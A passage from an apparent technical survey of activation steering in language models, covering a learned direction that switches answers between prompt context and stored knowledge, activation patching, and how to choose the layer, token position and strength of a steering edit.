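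Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the model, had a pair accuracy of only 45 percent on the main test set. Because it is hard to find the mechanism behind a choice that a model makes so unreliably, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 2,048 examples from the main set, changing only its attention components. This raised pair accuracy to 95 percent. Putting ten worked examples in the prompt instead raised it to 92 percent. The fine-tuned model also reached 92 percent on the two-step passages, but only 53 percent on arithmetic.

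### Finding the layers that register the instruction

To decide where in the fine-tuned model to look for a direction, the researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They save some of the model's activations on a source prompt, then use them to replace the matching activations as the model processes a target prompt. If the model gives the source prompt's answer, the copied activations carry enough information to determine that answer.

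They copied only the outputs of the attention steps at the last token, because attention brings information from the instruction and the passage to that position. As a check, they copied the last token's MLP outputs in every layer from one prompt into another with a different question. This didn't make the source prompt's answer likely.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, so there are more than four billion possible sets of layers to copy. The researchers used a search that needs far fewer runs:

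1. Copy from layer 0 upward, adding layers until the source answer becomes highly probable somewhere inside the model.
2. Remove layers from the bottom of that range for as long as the source answer stays probable.
3. If later layers suppress the source answer again, copy those too, one at a time, until it clearly beats the target answer at the output.

They used a patchscope to see which answer is probable partway through the model. In this technique, the model itself converts an intermediate activation into probabilities for words.

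They ran the search on several kinds of prompt pair. The table shows an example of each kind and the layers that were enough to change the answer.

| What differs between the prompts | Change in the answer | Layers copied |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction: "ignore" copied into "use" | London to Paris | 12–16 |
| Instruction: "use" copied into "ignore" | Paris to London | 13–15 |
| Question, with both prompts saying "ignore" | Rome to Paris | 15–21 and 24 |
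| Passage, with both prompts saying "use" | Rome to London | 15–25 and 30, or 24–31 |

The patchscope results suggest that layers 12 to 16 register the instruction and later layers retrieve the matching answer, rather than layers 12 to 16 adding the answer itself to the residual stream. When the researchers copied layers 13 to 15 from a "use" prompt, the contextual answer stayed improbable until after layer 24, then became dominant. Copying layers 24 to 31 alone was also enough to change one contextual answer into another, so the model can load that answer entirely in its last eight layers.

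Answers from memory are harder to separate from the instruction, because the layers that load them start at layer 15 and overlap with the layers that register the instruction. But copying layers 15 and 16 alone did not bring in a different answer from memory, so those two layers don't contain the whole answer.

Layer 24 seems to matter for both sources. Without it, the researchers could not effectively patch in either kind of answer. They hypothesize that it loads one or the other depending on what earlier layers have encoded. The exact layer numbers are also somewhat uncertain, because several sets of layers can produce the same change, and an earlier version of the paper listed slightly different layers, which the researchers had found by hand.

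### Training the direction

Layer 16 is the last layer in the range that registers the instruction, so the researchers looked for the direction in the last token's residual stream after that layer. This activation is written $h_s$ for the source prompt and $h_t$ for the target prompt. The researchers wanted to find a unit vector $u$ such that the activation's coordinate along it, $u^\top h$, encodes whether the model answers from its prompt or from memory.

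The matrix $P = uu^\top$ picks out the part of an activation that lies along $u$. Multiplying gives $Ph = u(u^\top h)$, which is $u$ times the coordinate. What remains, $(I-P)h$, is perpendicular to $u$, because $u^\top(I-P)h = u^\top h - (u^\top u)u^\top h = 0$. Any activation is the sum of the two parts:

$$h_t = (I-P)h_t + Ph_t$$

The patch replaces the second part with the one from the source prompt:

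$$\tilde h_t = (I-P)h_t + Ph_s = h_t + \big(u^\top(h_s - h_t)\big)\,u$$

The model then continues from $\tilde h_t$, which matches the target prompt's activation in everything except one number.

Training adjusts $u$ so that this one number is enough to change the answer. If $a_s$ is the correct answer to the source prompt and $\tilde p$ is the probability that the patched model assigns to it, the loss over $N$ examples is

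$$J(u) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log \tilde p\,(a_{s_n}\mid t_n)$$

Suppose the source prompt includes an instruction to ignore the context, the target prompt includes an instruction to use it, and the source answer is "Paris". If the patched model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the example adds 0.11 to the sum, and if it gives 0.1, the example adds 2.30. Training changes only $u$ and leaves the model's weights fixed. The examples include patches in both directions, so the same $u$ has to turn "London" into "Paris" and "Paris" into "London". The researchers trained only on pairs that the fine-tuned model answered correctly under both instructions.

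The patch formula also shows how the learned direction $u$ differs from a difference in means. The patch depends on $h_s - h_t$, the difference between the two runs, so it changes nothing if $u$ is perpendicular to that difference. If later layers don't respond to changes along $u$, the patch changes the activation but not the answer. The loss can therefore fall only if both conditions hold: the two runs differ along $u$, and later layers respond to that difference. A difference in means meets the first condition on average, but its calculation doesn't take the second into account.

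### Setting a coordinate and adding a vector

Once $u$ is trained, the source prompt is no longer necessary. The researchers replace its coordinate with a fixed number $c$:

$$\tilde h = (I-P)h + c\,u$$

For Llama, they used $c = 6$ to steer toward context and $c = -6$ to steer toward memory, values they chose based on validation performance.

Take an activation with three numbers, $h = (2, 1, -1)$, and the direction $u = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which has length one. The coordinate is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0 \times (-1) = 2$. The part of $h$ along $u$ is therefore $2u = (1.2, 1.6, 0)$, and the rest is $(0.8, -0.6, -1)$. To set the coordinate to −6, keep the rest and add $-6u = (-3.6, -4.8, 0)$:

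$$\tilde h = (0.8, -0.6, -1) + (-3.6, -4.8, 0) = (-2.8, -5.4, -1)$$

Setting the coordinate to 6 would give $(4.4, 4.2, -1)$ instead. The third entry stays at −1 in both cases because $u$ is zero there.

Adding a steering vector can produce the same result for this activation. The coordinate has to fall by 8, so adding $-8u$ also gives $(-2.8, -5.4, -1)$. The two methods give different results for a second prompt whose coordinate starts at −1. Adding $-8u$ takes it to −9, while setting the coordinate takes it to −6 again.

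| Prompt | Coordinate before | After adding $-8u$ | After setting to −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −6 | −6 |
| B | −1 | −9 | −6 |

Setting a coordinate to $c$ is the same as adding $u$ with a strength of $c - u^\top h$, which depends on the prompt. The change is larger for prompts that start further from $c$, and setting the coordinate a second time has no further effect. Setting also erases whatever the model had encoded along $u$. If prompt B's coordinate were lower because its passage looked unreliable, setting would remove the gap of 3 between the two prompts, whereas adding a fixed vector would preserve it. Removing the gap is desirable if the user wants to replace the value the model computed, but not if they only want to shift it.

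The control sets the coordinate to 6 or −6 on every prompt, well outside the usual range. In the versions of Llama that Minder and colleagues measured, the coordinate lay between roughly −3 and 2 on ordinary prompts. Training used only coordinates that occurred naturally, but the control's success doesn't show that differences of natural size would have been enough to switch the source of the answer.

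The signs and sizes of these settings can't be compared across models. Since $(-u)(-u)^\top = uu^\top$, a direction and its opposite are equivalent in training, so which sign corresponds to context is arbitrary. In Mistral, the settings were −5 for context and 5 for memory. In Gemma, they were 150 and −100, with the larger sizes presumably due to Gemma's much larger activations.

### Steering without the instruction

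To test the control, the researchers deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the coordinate instead. The two prompts in a pair then contain the same text, so an unsteered model that always picks its most likely answer would answer both the same way and score zero. Every correct pair therefore depends on the coordinate. The prompts still included a general request to answer "considering the provided context", which if anything makes steering toward memory harder.

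The researchers trained the direction in the fine-tuned instruct model and then used it, unchanged, in other versions of Llama-3.1-8B. These included the base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no training in following instructions. The table gives pair accuracy on the main test set, in percent:

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction in the prompt, unsteered | No instruction, coordinate set |
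|---|---|---|
| Instruct, fine-tuned on the task | 95 | 83 |
| Instruct, ten examples in the prompt | 92 | 83 |
| Instruct, no examples | 45 | 73 |
| Base, fine-tuned on the task | 83 | 20 |
| Base, ten examples in the prompt | 25 | 88 |
| Base, no examples | 0 | 0 |

Setting one coordinate in one layer of the fine-tuned model has most of the effect of an explicit instruction. The 73 percent for the ordinary instruct model is arguably the more important result, since that model was never trained on the task. Setting the coordinate controls the source of its answers far more reliably than making the same request in words.

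The base model without fine-tuning scores 0 percent with no examples, steered or not, and 88 percent with ten examples and the coordinate set. It probably fails without examples because it doesn't answer questions in the expected form, since all the prompts used a chat format, which base models haven't trained on. The examples fix that, but they don't teach the model to follow the instruction about which source to use. With the examples but no steering, it still gets only 25 percent of pairs right. Setting the coordinate then selects the source for the model.

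The direction gave similar results when the prompt replaced the worded instruction with a line reading "Context weight: 1" or "Context weight: 0". The researchers had trained the direction on instructions in words, but it still reached 81 percent in a model fine-tuned on the numeric format, so it can't depend entirely on phrases such as "ignore the context".

### Other passages and other models

The direction also works on passages that need a further step of reasoning. On the two-step Fakepedia set, with the coordinate set, the fine-tuned instruct model scored 77 percent, the ordinary instruct model 69 percent and the base model with examples 81 percent. With the instruction in the prompt and no steering, they scored 92, 35 and 26 percent. The ten examples in the base model's prompt all came from the main set, so none of them were two-step passages.

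Minder and colleagues repeated the procedure on Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, training a new direction for each. In each cell below, the number before the arrow is pair accuracy with the instruction and no steering, and the number after it is pair accuracy when the coordinate is set and no instruction is given.

| Model | Main set | Two-step passages | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, instruct, fine-tuned | 84 → 48 | 81 → 25 | 65 → 18 |
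| Gemma, instruct | 44 → 60 | 67 → 60 | 55 → 29 |
| Gemma, base with examples | 0 → 76 | 0 → 52 | 0 → 40 |
| Mistral, instruct, fine-tuned | 92 → 74 | 53 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| Mistral, instruct | 10 → 72 | 15 → 61 | 10 → 0 |
| Mistral, base with examples | 23 → 92 | 14 → 45 | 10 → 0 |

Mistral behaves much like Llama on the main set. The results for Gemma are weaker. In the version where the researchers trained the direction, setting the coordinate achieves little more than half the accuracy of the instruction, and less than a third on two-step passages. Oddly, the same direction works better in the other two versions of Gemma.

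Lou and colleagues also tested the method as a baseline for their own steering vector, in four models on NQ-Swap and MacNoise. It raised the rate of the wanted answer in all 16 comparisons, by 2 to 26 percentage points, but always by less than their vector did. In Llama on NQ-Swap, it raised answers from memory to 53.5 percent and contextual answers by only about 3 points, to 52.3 percent. A pair counts only if both answers are right, so pair accuracy on these outputs could not exceed 52.3 percent, well below the 73 percent that the ordinary instruct model reached on Fakepedia. Among other differences between the tests, Fakepedia prompts ask for one word, while NQ-Swap outputs are longer and can lose credit by mentioning both answers. Even so, the high Fakepedia scores are a poor guide to how well the method will work on real search questions.

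### When the answer is not in the prompt

Arithmetic was the hardest test for the control in Llama too. Setting the coordinate gave a pair accuracy of 37 percent in the fine-tuned instruct model, 41 percent in the ordinary instruct model and 35 percent in the base model with examples. Minder and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to contexts that don't contain an answer the model can copy. Some contexts give the final answer, such as (5 + 1) / 2 = 7, but others change only part of the problem, such as 5 + 1 = 8, so the model still has to work out the answer. Both fine-tuned and steered models did better when they could copy it.

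The control may be good at selecting which of two available answers the model gives, but much worse at making the model reason from the prompt. The two-step passages are limited evidence against this, because their answers can still be copied. In one of the paper's examples, London is the capital of France and Tunis is in the same country as London. The model has to connect the two sentences to conclude that Tunis is in France, but it can copy "France" from the prompt. When a context states only that 5 = 9, the answer to (5 + 1) / 2 isn't in the prompt, so the model has to calculate it from the false premise.

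The weak arithmetic results are not entirely due to steering. The fine-tuned Llama scores only 53 percent with an explicit instruction, and the ordinary instruct model scores 31 percent, which is lower than its steered score.

Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) found a clearer failure in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, which studied tasks where a model's expectations about likely text cause errors. When asked to count a row of identical letters, Llama 3 8B tends to answer with a multiple of ten. When asked to join the first letters of several words, it tends to produce a common word even when the letters spell something else. The researchers expected that steering the model to rely more on its context would weaken these tendencies, and they applied the method of Minder and colleagues at layer 16.

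Steering lowered accuracy from 11.5 to 9.5 percent on counting and from 12.8 to 3.9 percent on first letters. Other steering strengths lowered it further. But the model was capable of better answers, since adding the words "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.2 percent on counting and 46.3 percent on first letters.

Zhang and colleagues used a scaling factor of −1 and Llama 3 rather than Llama 3.1, so the method may have failed partly because it didn't transfer well to their setup. But the result also fits the pattern in the arithmetic test, because a row of 23 letters doesn't contain the number 23 for the model to copy. If the direction governed every conflict between a model's expectations and its prompt, it should have helped here, as the added sentence did. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the direction selects between a stored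 answer and one written in the prompt.

### Whether the direction is fundamental

By calling the direction fundamental, Minder and colleagues propose that different ways of teaching a model the task all work by setting the value along this direction, and that other language models contain a similar one. Results from Gemma and Mistral give some support to the second proposal, but training a separate direction in each model shows only that the procedure works there, and it works unevenly in Gemma.

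The best evidence for the first proposal is that the direction also works in the ordinary instruct model and the base model, neither of which was trained on the task. Fine-tuning therefore can't have created the pathway that the direction acts on.

The fine-tuned base model is the main evidence against the idea that fine-tuning always works by setting this coordinate. It scores 83 percent with the instruction, but setting the coordinate gets only 20 percent of pairs right, or 37 percent in the version fine-tuned on numerical weights. The researchers suggest this is because its weights are probably the furthest from those of the model where they trained the direction. Even if that is correct, a model can learn to switch between sources without keeping this direction as an effective control.

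They also measured how far apart the two instructions push the coordinate in unsteered models. Across 12 versions of Llama (the six in the results table, each with both instruction formats), the gap between the two average coordinates correlated with pair accuracy at 0.908. In Gemma and Mistral the correlation was above 0.87. Models that do the task well therefore register the instruction along this direction, but the correlation doesn't show that the direction influences the answer. A model that barely distinguishes the two instructions will score badly and have similar activations under both, so a direction that only recorded the instruction could show much the same correlation.

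Choosing a direction for its effect raises a deeper problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a direction can change a model's behaviour through a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 when the instruction is to ignore the context and −1 when it is to use it, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is 0 on every ordinary prompt, but raising it would make the model answer from memory. Neither number explains how the model normally chooses between the context and memory.

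Now take $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the two. The source activation $(1, 0)$ has a coordinate of $1/\sqrt 2$ and the target activation $(-1, 0)$ has a coordinate of $-1/\sqrt 2$. The difference is $\sqrt 2$, so patching gives

$$\tilde h_t = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt 2} = (0, 1)$$

The second number changes from 0 to 1, a value it never takes without intervention, and the model answers from memory. Training would favor this direction because the loss depends only on the answer. The coordinate also separates the two instructions perfectly in unsteered runs, so a strong correlation like the one in Llama can't rule out the problem.

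Copying the entire activation would expose the illusion. It would turn $(-1, 0)$ into $(1, 0)$, leaving the second number at 0 and the answer unchanged. If patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the entire activation, at least some of that effect does not reflect how the model normally works. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports this excess for single directions trained to produce an effect. It also reports effects through dormant pathways in unmodified models on natural tasks, mostly through attention. Makelov and colleagues had argued, however, that directions in the residual stream, where Minder and colleagues trained theirs, are less prone to the illusion. The dormant-pathway effects can occur even when the edit is no larger than the natural difference between the two runs, and setting a coordinate to 6 or −6 goes well beyond that difference.

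One dimension may not always be enough. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used the same kind of patching objective to train directions for a related choice between two values that both appear in the prompt, such as the colour of a cup that is blue in reality and green in a painting. Full control required a subspace of up to four dimensions. Their experiments do favour training over simpler constructions, since the trained subspaces controlled the answer in cases where hand-built edits at a single position had failed.

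This weakens the claim that the unedited model uses the direction to choose between the passage and its memory. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* points out that steering a model along a direction doesn't establish that the model uses it when unedited. The direction is still just as useful for controlling the source of the answer, because a user who wants answers from the passage doesn't need the model to reach them by its usual route.

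## Choosing the layer, the token and the strength

Steering a model requires choosing a layer, the tokens to edit in that layer, and how far to move their activations. A steering vector can have no effect if it is applied in the wrong layer. If it is applied at the wrong token, it can stop the model from repeating a false answer without making it give the true one. The edit must be strong enough to change the answer but not so strong that the output becomes nonsense. The settings also depend on each other, so a strength that works in one layer may be too weak or too strong in another.

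### Finding the layer

The most direct method is a sweep: add the vector in each layer in turn and keep the layer with the best score on validation questions. This is slow, since testing 32 layers at nine strengths takes 288 runs through the questions. Lou and colleagues choose the layer before they steer at all. They take the layer $i$ where the two averages behind their vector have the lowest cosine similarity:

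$$\ell = \arg\min_i \frac{\bar h^{i}_{\text{question alone}} \cdot \bar h^{i}_{\text{with false passage}}}{\lVert \bar h^{i}_{\text{question alone}}\rVert \, \lVert \bar h^{i}_{\text{with false passage}}\rVert}$$

The invented averages from the earlier example, $(4, 0, 3)$ and $(1, 6, 3)$, have a cosine of 0.38. If the averages in another layer were $(4, 1, 3)$ and $(4, 2, 3)$, their cosine would be 0.98, and the rule would select the layer with the lower cosine. The researchers exclude the final layer when its low cosine only reflects the answer the model is about to give. The rule selects layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, 16 in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral, and 21 in Qwen3-8B.

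A low cosine shows that the passage changes the activations, but not that this change affects the model's answer. The rule could therefore pick a layer where the change mostly reflects the presence of text. The researchers steered at individual layers and compared the results with the cosines. Layers with lower cosines generally steered better, while very early and very late layers had weaker or one-sided effects. The rule is therefore a reasonable shortcut for this vector.

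Zhao and colleagues also got their best single-layer results in the middle layers of both Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B. They had trained linear classifiers on the residual stream to detect whether a passage contradicted the model's memory, and these were also most accurate in the middle layers.

But the choice of middle layer varies widely. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, Lou and colleagues edit layer 16, while Zhao and colleagues edit layers 23 to 25 and 29 to 31. In 32-layer versions of Llama, the choices range from layer 10 to layers 13–16, and Minder and colleagues chose layer 16 after copying activations between runs. Each group built its control from a different contrast, so there is little reason to expect a single best layer.

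Steering at the middle layer can also fail completely. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) measures how readable a concept already is at each layer by applying the model's final word-prediction step to that layer's activations. Across 24 pairs of concepts and five models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.92 with how well steering worked at each layer. In a test that steered Gemma-2-2B and OLMo-2-1B toward particular entities, steering at the layer recommended by this measure redirected the output, while steering at the middle layer had no effect.

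The position of the edit within a layer can also matter. Lou and colleagues normally edit the residual stream after a layer's MLP step. They compared this with editing between the attention and MLP steps, retuning the strength each time. When they steered Gemma toward memory, editing after the MLP step produced the wanted answer 80.9 percent of the time, compared with 33.8 percent for editing before it, which was barely above the unsteered rate. But editing before the MLP step worked better for steering Qwen toward memory (62.4 percent against 54.6) and Mistral toward context (71.1 percent against 60.2).

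The best layer may also differ from prompt to prompt. *Where to Steer* (2026) trains a predictor to choose a layer for each prompt, using examples labelled with the layer that steered best. The predictor needs its own training and testing.

### Three positions in the prompt

Farahani and colleagues studied the choice of token in most detail. They tested their vector, built by contrasting irrelevant with relevant sentences, in three instruction-tuned models: Gemma2-2B, OLMo-2 1B, and T5Gemma-2B, which reads the prompt with one network and writes the answer with another. They computed a separate vector at the subject of the question ("France"), the false answer in the passage ("London") and the last token of the prompt, and added each vector at the position it came from.

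The tests of steering toward memory used firmly worded false statements, while the tests of steering toward context used vague sentences such as "Official logs include the London entry." Both used strengths of 1, 3, 30 and 100, on 300 questions from each of the test sets PopQA and EntityQuestions, which are similar.

They also tracked perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of $T$ tokens,

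$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

Perplexity is 4 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, and 100 if it gives every token a probability of 1/100. A sudden rise usually means the text has stopped making sense. A low value is less informative, because a model stuck repeating one word can give each repetition a very high probability.

Steering toward context worked at all three positions (the false answer's tokens, the subject and the last token) with a strength of −3, and it raised perplexity very little. Steering toward memory needed a strength of +30, worked only at the false answer's tokens, and raised perplexity sharply. At the other two positions, it made the model repeat the false answer much less often but did not restore the true answer. The most effective layers also differed. On PopQA, steering Gemma toward memory worked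 best in layer 6 and steering it toward context worked best in layer 12.

A strength of 1 was too weak in either direction. At 100 the text became incoherent, although its word overlap with the wanted answer often stayed high. Choosing the strength with a score that only measures how well the output matches the wanted answer could therefore lead to one at which the model can no longer write a sentence.

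These are the highest rates of wanted answers that any layer reached on PopQA, in percent, with the edit at the false answer's tokens:

| Model | Toward memory, question first | Toward memory, passage first | Toward context, question first | Toward context, passage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 66 | 54 | 34 | 3 |
| T5Gemma-2B | 74 | 70 | 46 | 21 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 25 | 52 | 15 | 8 |

The table uses the figures in the paper's captions, which sometimes differ from those in its text. For Gemma on EntityQuestions, the rate toward memory is 53 percent in the caption and 42 percent in the text. For T5Gemma, it is 46 percent in the caption and 54 percent in the text. Gemma's rate on PopQA is 66 percent in both.

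Success rates are higher toward memory than toward context in every row, although the paper's title describes copying as easier to induce than recall. Copying is easier in that it takes a smaller multiple of the vector, works at more positions and does less damage to the text. The context test is also harder, because the model has to name London as the capital of France just because an unrelated sentence mentioned London, while the memory test requires a fact the model knows.

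### How the vector may block attention

Farahani and colleagues propose that the vector works at the false answer because it stops later tokens from reading that word. When an attention head reads from one token to another, it multiplies a query vector $q$ from the reading token with a key computed from the other token's activation $h$. A higher product means more attention. If $W_K$ is the matrix that produces keys, and one ignores the rescaling that models apply first, adding the steering vector changes the product to

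$$q \cdot W_K(h + \alpha v) = q \cdot W_K h + \alpha\,(q \cdot W_K v)$$

If the last term is large and negative, the head gives "London" almost no weight, and the information it would have copied never reaches the end of the prompt.

The researchers looked for this effect in Gemma on 1,434 PopQA questions with single-token answers. In every layer, they recorded the highest attention from any head to the false answer and to the question's subject. When they steered toward memory at the false answer's token, attention to that token fell in later layers, attention to the subject rose, and the model's most probable answer switched from the false one to the true one. Steering at the other two positions did not produce such a clear pattern. Steering toward the prompt instead increased attention to the passage.

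The measurements fit the idea of blocked attention, but adding 30 times the vector may instead overwrite so much of the activation for "London" that little is left to copy. Adding a random vector of the same length at the same token would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report that test. A caption in its appendix describes steering toward memory on EntityQuestions as successful from all positions, which conflicts with the main finding.

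Editing the false answer's tokens is also less practical, because the user has to know which word in the passage is false and could then just delete it. The last token is always easy to find, and three other groups have steered models toward answers from memory by editing there. Farahani and colleagues argue that the last token comes too late, when the model is already set to answer from the passage, but this can't be true of every model and layer.

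Even near the end of the prompt, the choice of token matters. Lou and colleagues compared two positions called question-final and answer-final, presumably the end of the question and the end of the "Answer:" label after it. Steering toward context worked better at question-final in all four models, by 1.5 to 11.5 percentage points. Steering toward memory worked better at answer-final in Llama (by 8.8 points) and Mistral (by 4.9), but worse there in Qwen and Gemma.

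### Why more strength eventually hurts

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain mathematically why an answer can become more likely and then less likely as the strength grows. They study a simplified model in which the steered activation leads straight to the word probabilities. Let $m_z$ be the amount by which the vector raises the score of word $z$ for each unit of strength. Then

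$$p_z(\alpha) = \frac{p_z(0)\,e^{\alpha m_z}}{\sum_y p_y(0)\,e^{\alpha m_y}}, \qquad \frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_z(\alpha) = m_z - \sum_y p_y(\alpha)\,m_y$$

A word gains probability as long as its $m_z$ is above the current average. But the average rises with the strength, because probability moves to the words that the vector favours most. Once the average passes $m_z$, the word starts to lose probability.

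Suppose a passage gives London as the capital of France, and the vector has $m = 0$ for "London", 2 for "Paris" and 3 for some irrelevant word. With invented starting probabilities, the formula gives:

| Strength | London | Paris | Irrelevant word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.443 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.816 | 0.166 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 8 | 0.000 | 0.032 | 0.968 |

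A strength of 3 works well, and 8 makes the model write the irrelevant word almost every time. The best strength depends on the starting probabilities, so no fixed value is best for every prompt. Real models have more layers after the edit, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in experiments on eleven language models. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a similar curve for persona traits at strengths from 1 to 20. The traits usually peaked at low to moderate strength, while coherence and relevance kept falling as strength increased.

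Lou and colleagues' results on MacNoise show how this can mislead a researcher choosing a strength. Their appendix gives the rate of answers from memory in Llama together with the number of "valid" outputs, a term the table leaves undefined. If the rates count only valid outputs, multiplying the two gives the number of answers from memory:

| Strength | Answers from memory (%) | Valid outputs | Implied number of answers from memory |
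|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7 | 1,047 | 489 |
| 1.2 | 71.1 | 849 | 604 |
| 1.6 (selected) | 72.4 | 749 | 542 |
| 1.8 | 70.4 | 689 | 485 |
| 2.0 | 62.3 | 159 | 99 |

On this reading, the selected strength has the highest percentage but produces fewer answers from memory than 1.2 does. It is also close to a steep drop in valid outputs, since raising the strength from 1.8 to 2.0 removes more than three-quarters of them. In the other direction, the rate of answers from the prompt halves between −1.4 and −1.6. On MemoTrap and CounterFact, the implied number of answers from memory is lower at the selected strength than with no steering.

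### Comparing strengths across layers and models

The number $\alpha$ means little by itself, because its effect depends on the length of the vector and the size of the activations. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the unsteered residual stream in that layer:

$$\eta = \frac{\lVert \alpha v \rVert}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h \rVert}$$

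If $v$ has length 2 and $\alpha$ is 10, the edit has length 20. In a layer where activations have an average length of 40, the edit is half as long as a typical activation, so $\eta$ is 0.5. In a later layer where the average length is 200, $\eta$ for the same edit is only 0.1.

The strengths +30 and −3 in Farahani and colleagues' experiments are hard to compare directly because they worked best in different layers, where the vectors and activations may have had different lengths. The edit toward memory was therefore not necessarily ten times as large relative to the activations. The researchers also tried nothing between 3 and 30, so steering toward memory might have worked at 8 or 10 with less harm to the text.

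### Is steering toward memory harder?

Zhao and colleagues agree that steering a model toward the context is easier than steering it toward memory. Their method, SpARE, gained 12 to 22 percentage points when steering toward memory and 23 to 35 when steering toward context, depending on the model and test set. They also looked only at prompts where the unsteered model gave the unwanted answer, which removes any advantage one source may have had before steering. Every method they tested was worse at switching answers from context to memory than from memory to context. They suggest that this is because models prefer the context.

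Lou and colleagues mostly found the opposite. On NQ-Swap, their vector produced larger gains toward memory than toward context in three of their four models, all except Qwen.

Different starting rates are an obvious explanation, since a model that already gives many contextual answers has less room to give more. The starting rate does matter within a single model. When Lou and colleagues increased the strength of the contextual evidence from 1 to 8 on their scale, Llama's unsteered rate of contextual answers rose from 49.4 to 73.5 percent. The gain from steering toward context fell from 6.1 to 1.3 percentage points, and the gain from steering toward memory rose from 23.1 to 30.8.

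But starting rates can't explain the disagreement between the two papers. Before steering, Zhao and colleagues' Llama3-8B answered from memory 27 percent of the time and from context 43 percent of the time on NQ-Swap, close to the 34 and 49 percent for Lou and colleagues' Llama. SpARE achieved 28 percent of the possible gain toward memory and 61 percent toward context, while Lou and colleagues' vector achieved 35 and 12 percent.

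The contrasts are a more likely cause. Lou and colleagues' vector can steer toward memory partly by weakening the effect of any passage, which SpARE's contrast doesn't allow. Farahani and colleagues' vector is based on whether a sentence is relevant, and relevance is hard to undo when the sentence directly answers the question. Their prompt also tells the model to copy from the context, and steering toward memory has to overcome that instruction.

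The scoring differs too. Lou and colleagues' instruction-tuned models often add corrections, such as "should be 23, not 360." These outputs contain both answers and so earn no credit, which probably lowers the models' scores for steering toward the context. Zhao and colleagues' prompts include worked examples that encourage short answers.

The steering strengths don't show a consistent pattern either. For SpARE in Gemma2-9B, Zhao and colleagues selected a strength of 3 for steering toward context and 1.8 for steering toward memory, the reverse of what Farahani and colleagues found. The evidence supports the claim that one direction can be harder than the other for a particular combination of model, prompt and vector, but not a general rule that memory is harder to restore.

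### A vector doesn't supply a missing fact

All of these experiments use questions that the model can answer without the passage. This matters because the same vector has to produce "Paris" for a question about France and "Tokyo" for one about Japan. Averaging over many questions removes most of what is specific to any one answer, so the vector can only change how the model uses information it already has. If the model never learned a country's capital, steering it toward memory can at best produce a guess. Likewise, steering toward context works only if the passage contains the answer or enough information to work it out.

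Jumle tried to store facts in vectors. For example, Jumle took a vector from a conversation in which the user said their dog was called Pepper, then added it in a later conversation that didn't mention the name. Across twelve such facts and two Qwen models, at most 15 percent of replies used the fact correctly, compared with 96 to 98 percent when the fact was in the prompt. Doubling the vector's strength mostly produced loops, such as "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". The vector had stored the word but not its connection to the question.

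Steering toward memory can fail even when the model has the correct fact in memory. In one of Lou and colleagues' examples, a passage places George V Coast in Africa, although Llama has its correct location, Antarctica, in memory. At a strength of 3, the model still answered "Africa" and only added remarks about the region's "unique geology and geography". In another example, a passage puts the military's last draft in the 7th century. Steering toward memory produced a statement about the Vietnam War ending in 1975 instead of the correct year of the last draft, 1973.

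### Choosing the settings on validation data

These results suggest the following procedure for a control that works in both directions:

1. Divide the questions into separate sets for computing the vector, choosing the settings and final testing, with no fact in more than one set. Record how often the unsteered model gives each answer, and how often it is right without a passage.
2. Use the cosine rule to shortlist layers, or scan every layer at one modest strength. Test the shortlist in both directions, and use two layers if the directions need different ones.
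3. Start with the last token of the prompt, which doesn't require knowing the false answer. Compare it with neighbouring positions, such as the end of the question.
4. Search for the strength separately in each direction, first in large steps and then in small ones. Count wanted answers as a share of all questions, including those with broken outputs, and reject any strength that damages the text or sits next to a sudden drop.
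5. Fix all the settings and run the final test once.

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) gives an example of the search in step 4. The researchers tried whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 in two layers, kept only combinations with an average coherence score of at least 75, and then varied the strength in steps of 0.1 around the best one. In the first search, they tested each combination on only five questions, which is too few to distinguish settings with similar effects.

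The last step is easy to violate. Lou and colleagues state that they chose strengths on NQ-Swap and kept them for other datasets. But the selected strengths in their sensitivity table differ between datasets, and each produces the highest rate among the strengths shown for its dataset and direction. If the test questions influenced those choices, the rates in that table are too high.

Raj tested a strict version of the procedure on seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. He chose the layer by its effect on behaviour, then chose the strongest useful setting that kept losses on three general benchmarks within a limit, and kept both fixed for the test. The effects on behaviour carried over well to new questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between validation and test results. The limits on damage held less reliably. When the allowed loss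 was 1 percentage point, only 37.5 percent of the chosen settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new data. The share rose to 72.7 percent with a limit of 3 points, but only to 76.8 percent with a limit of 5.

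## Finding and editing sparse autoencoder features

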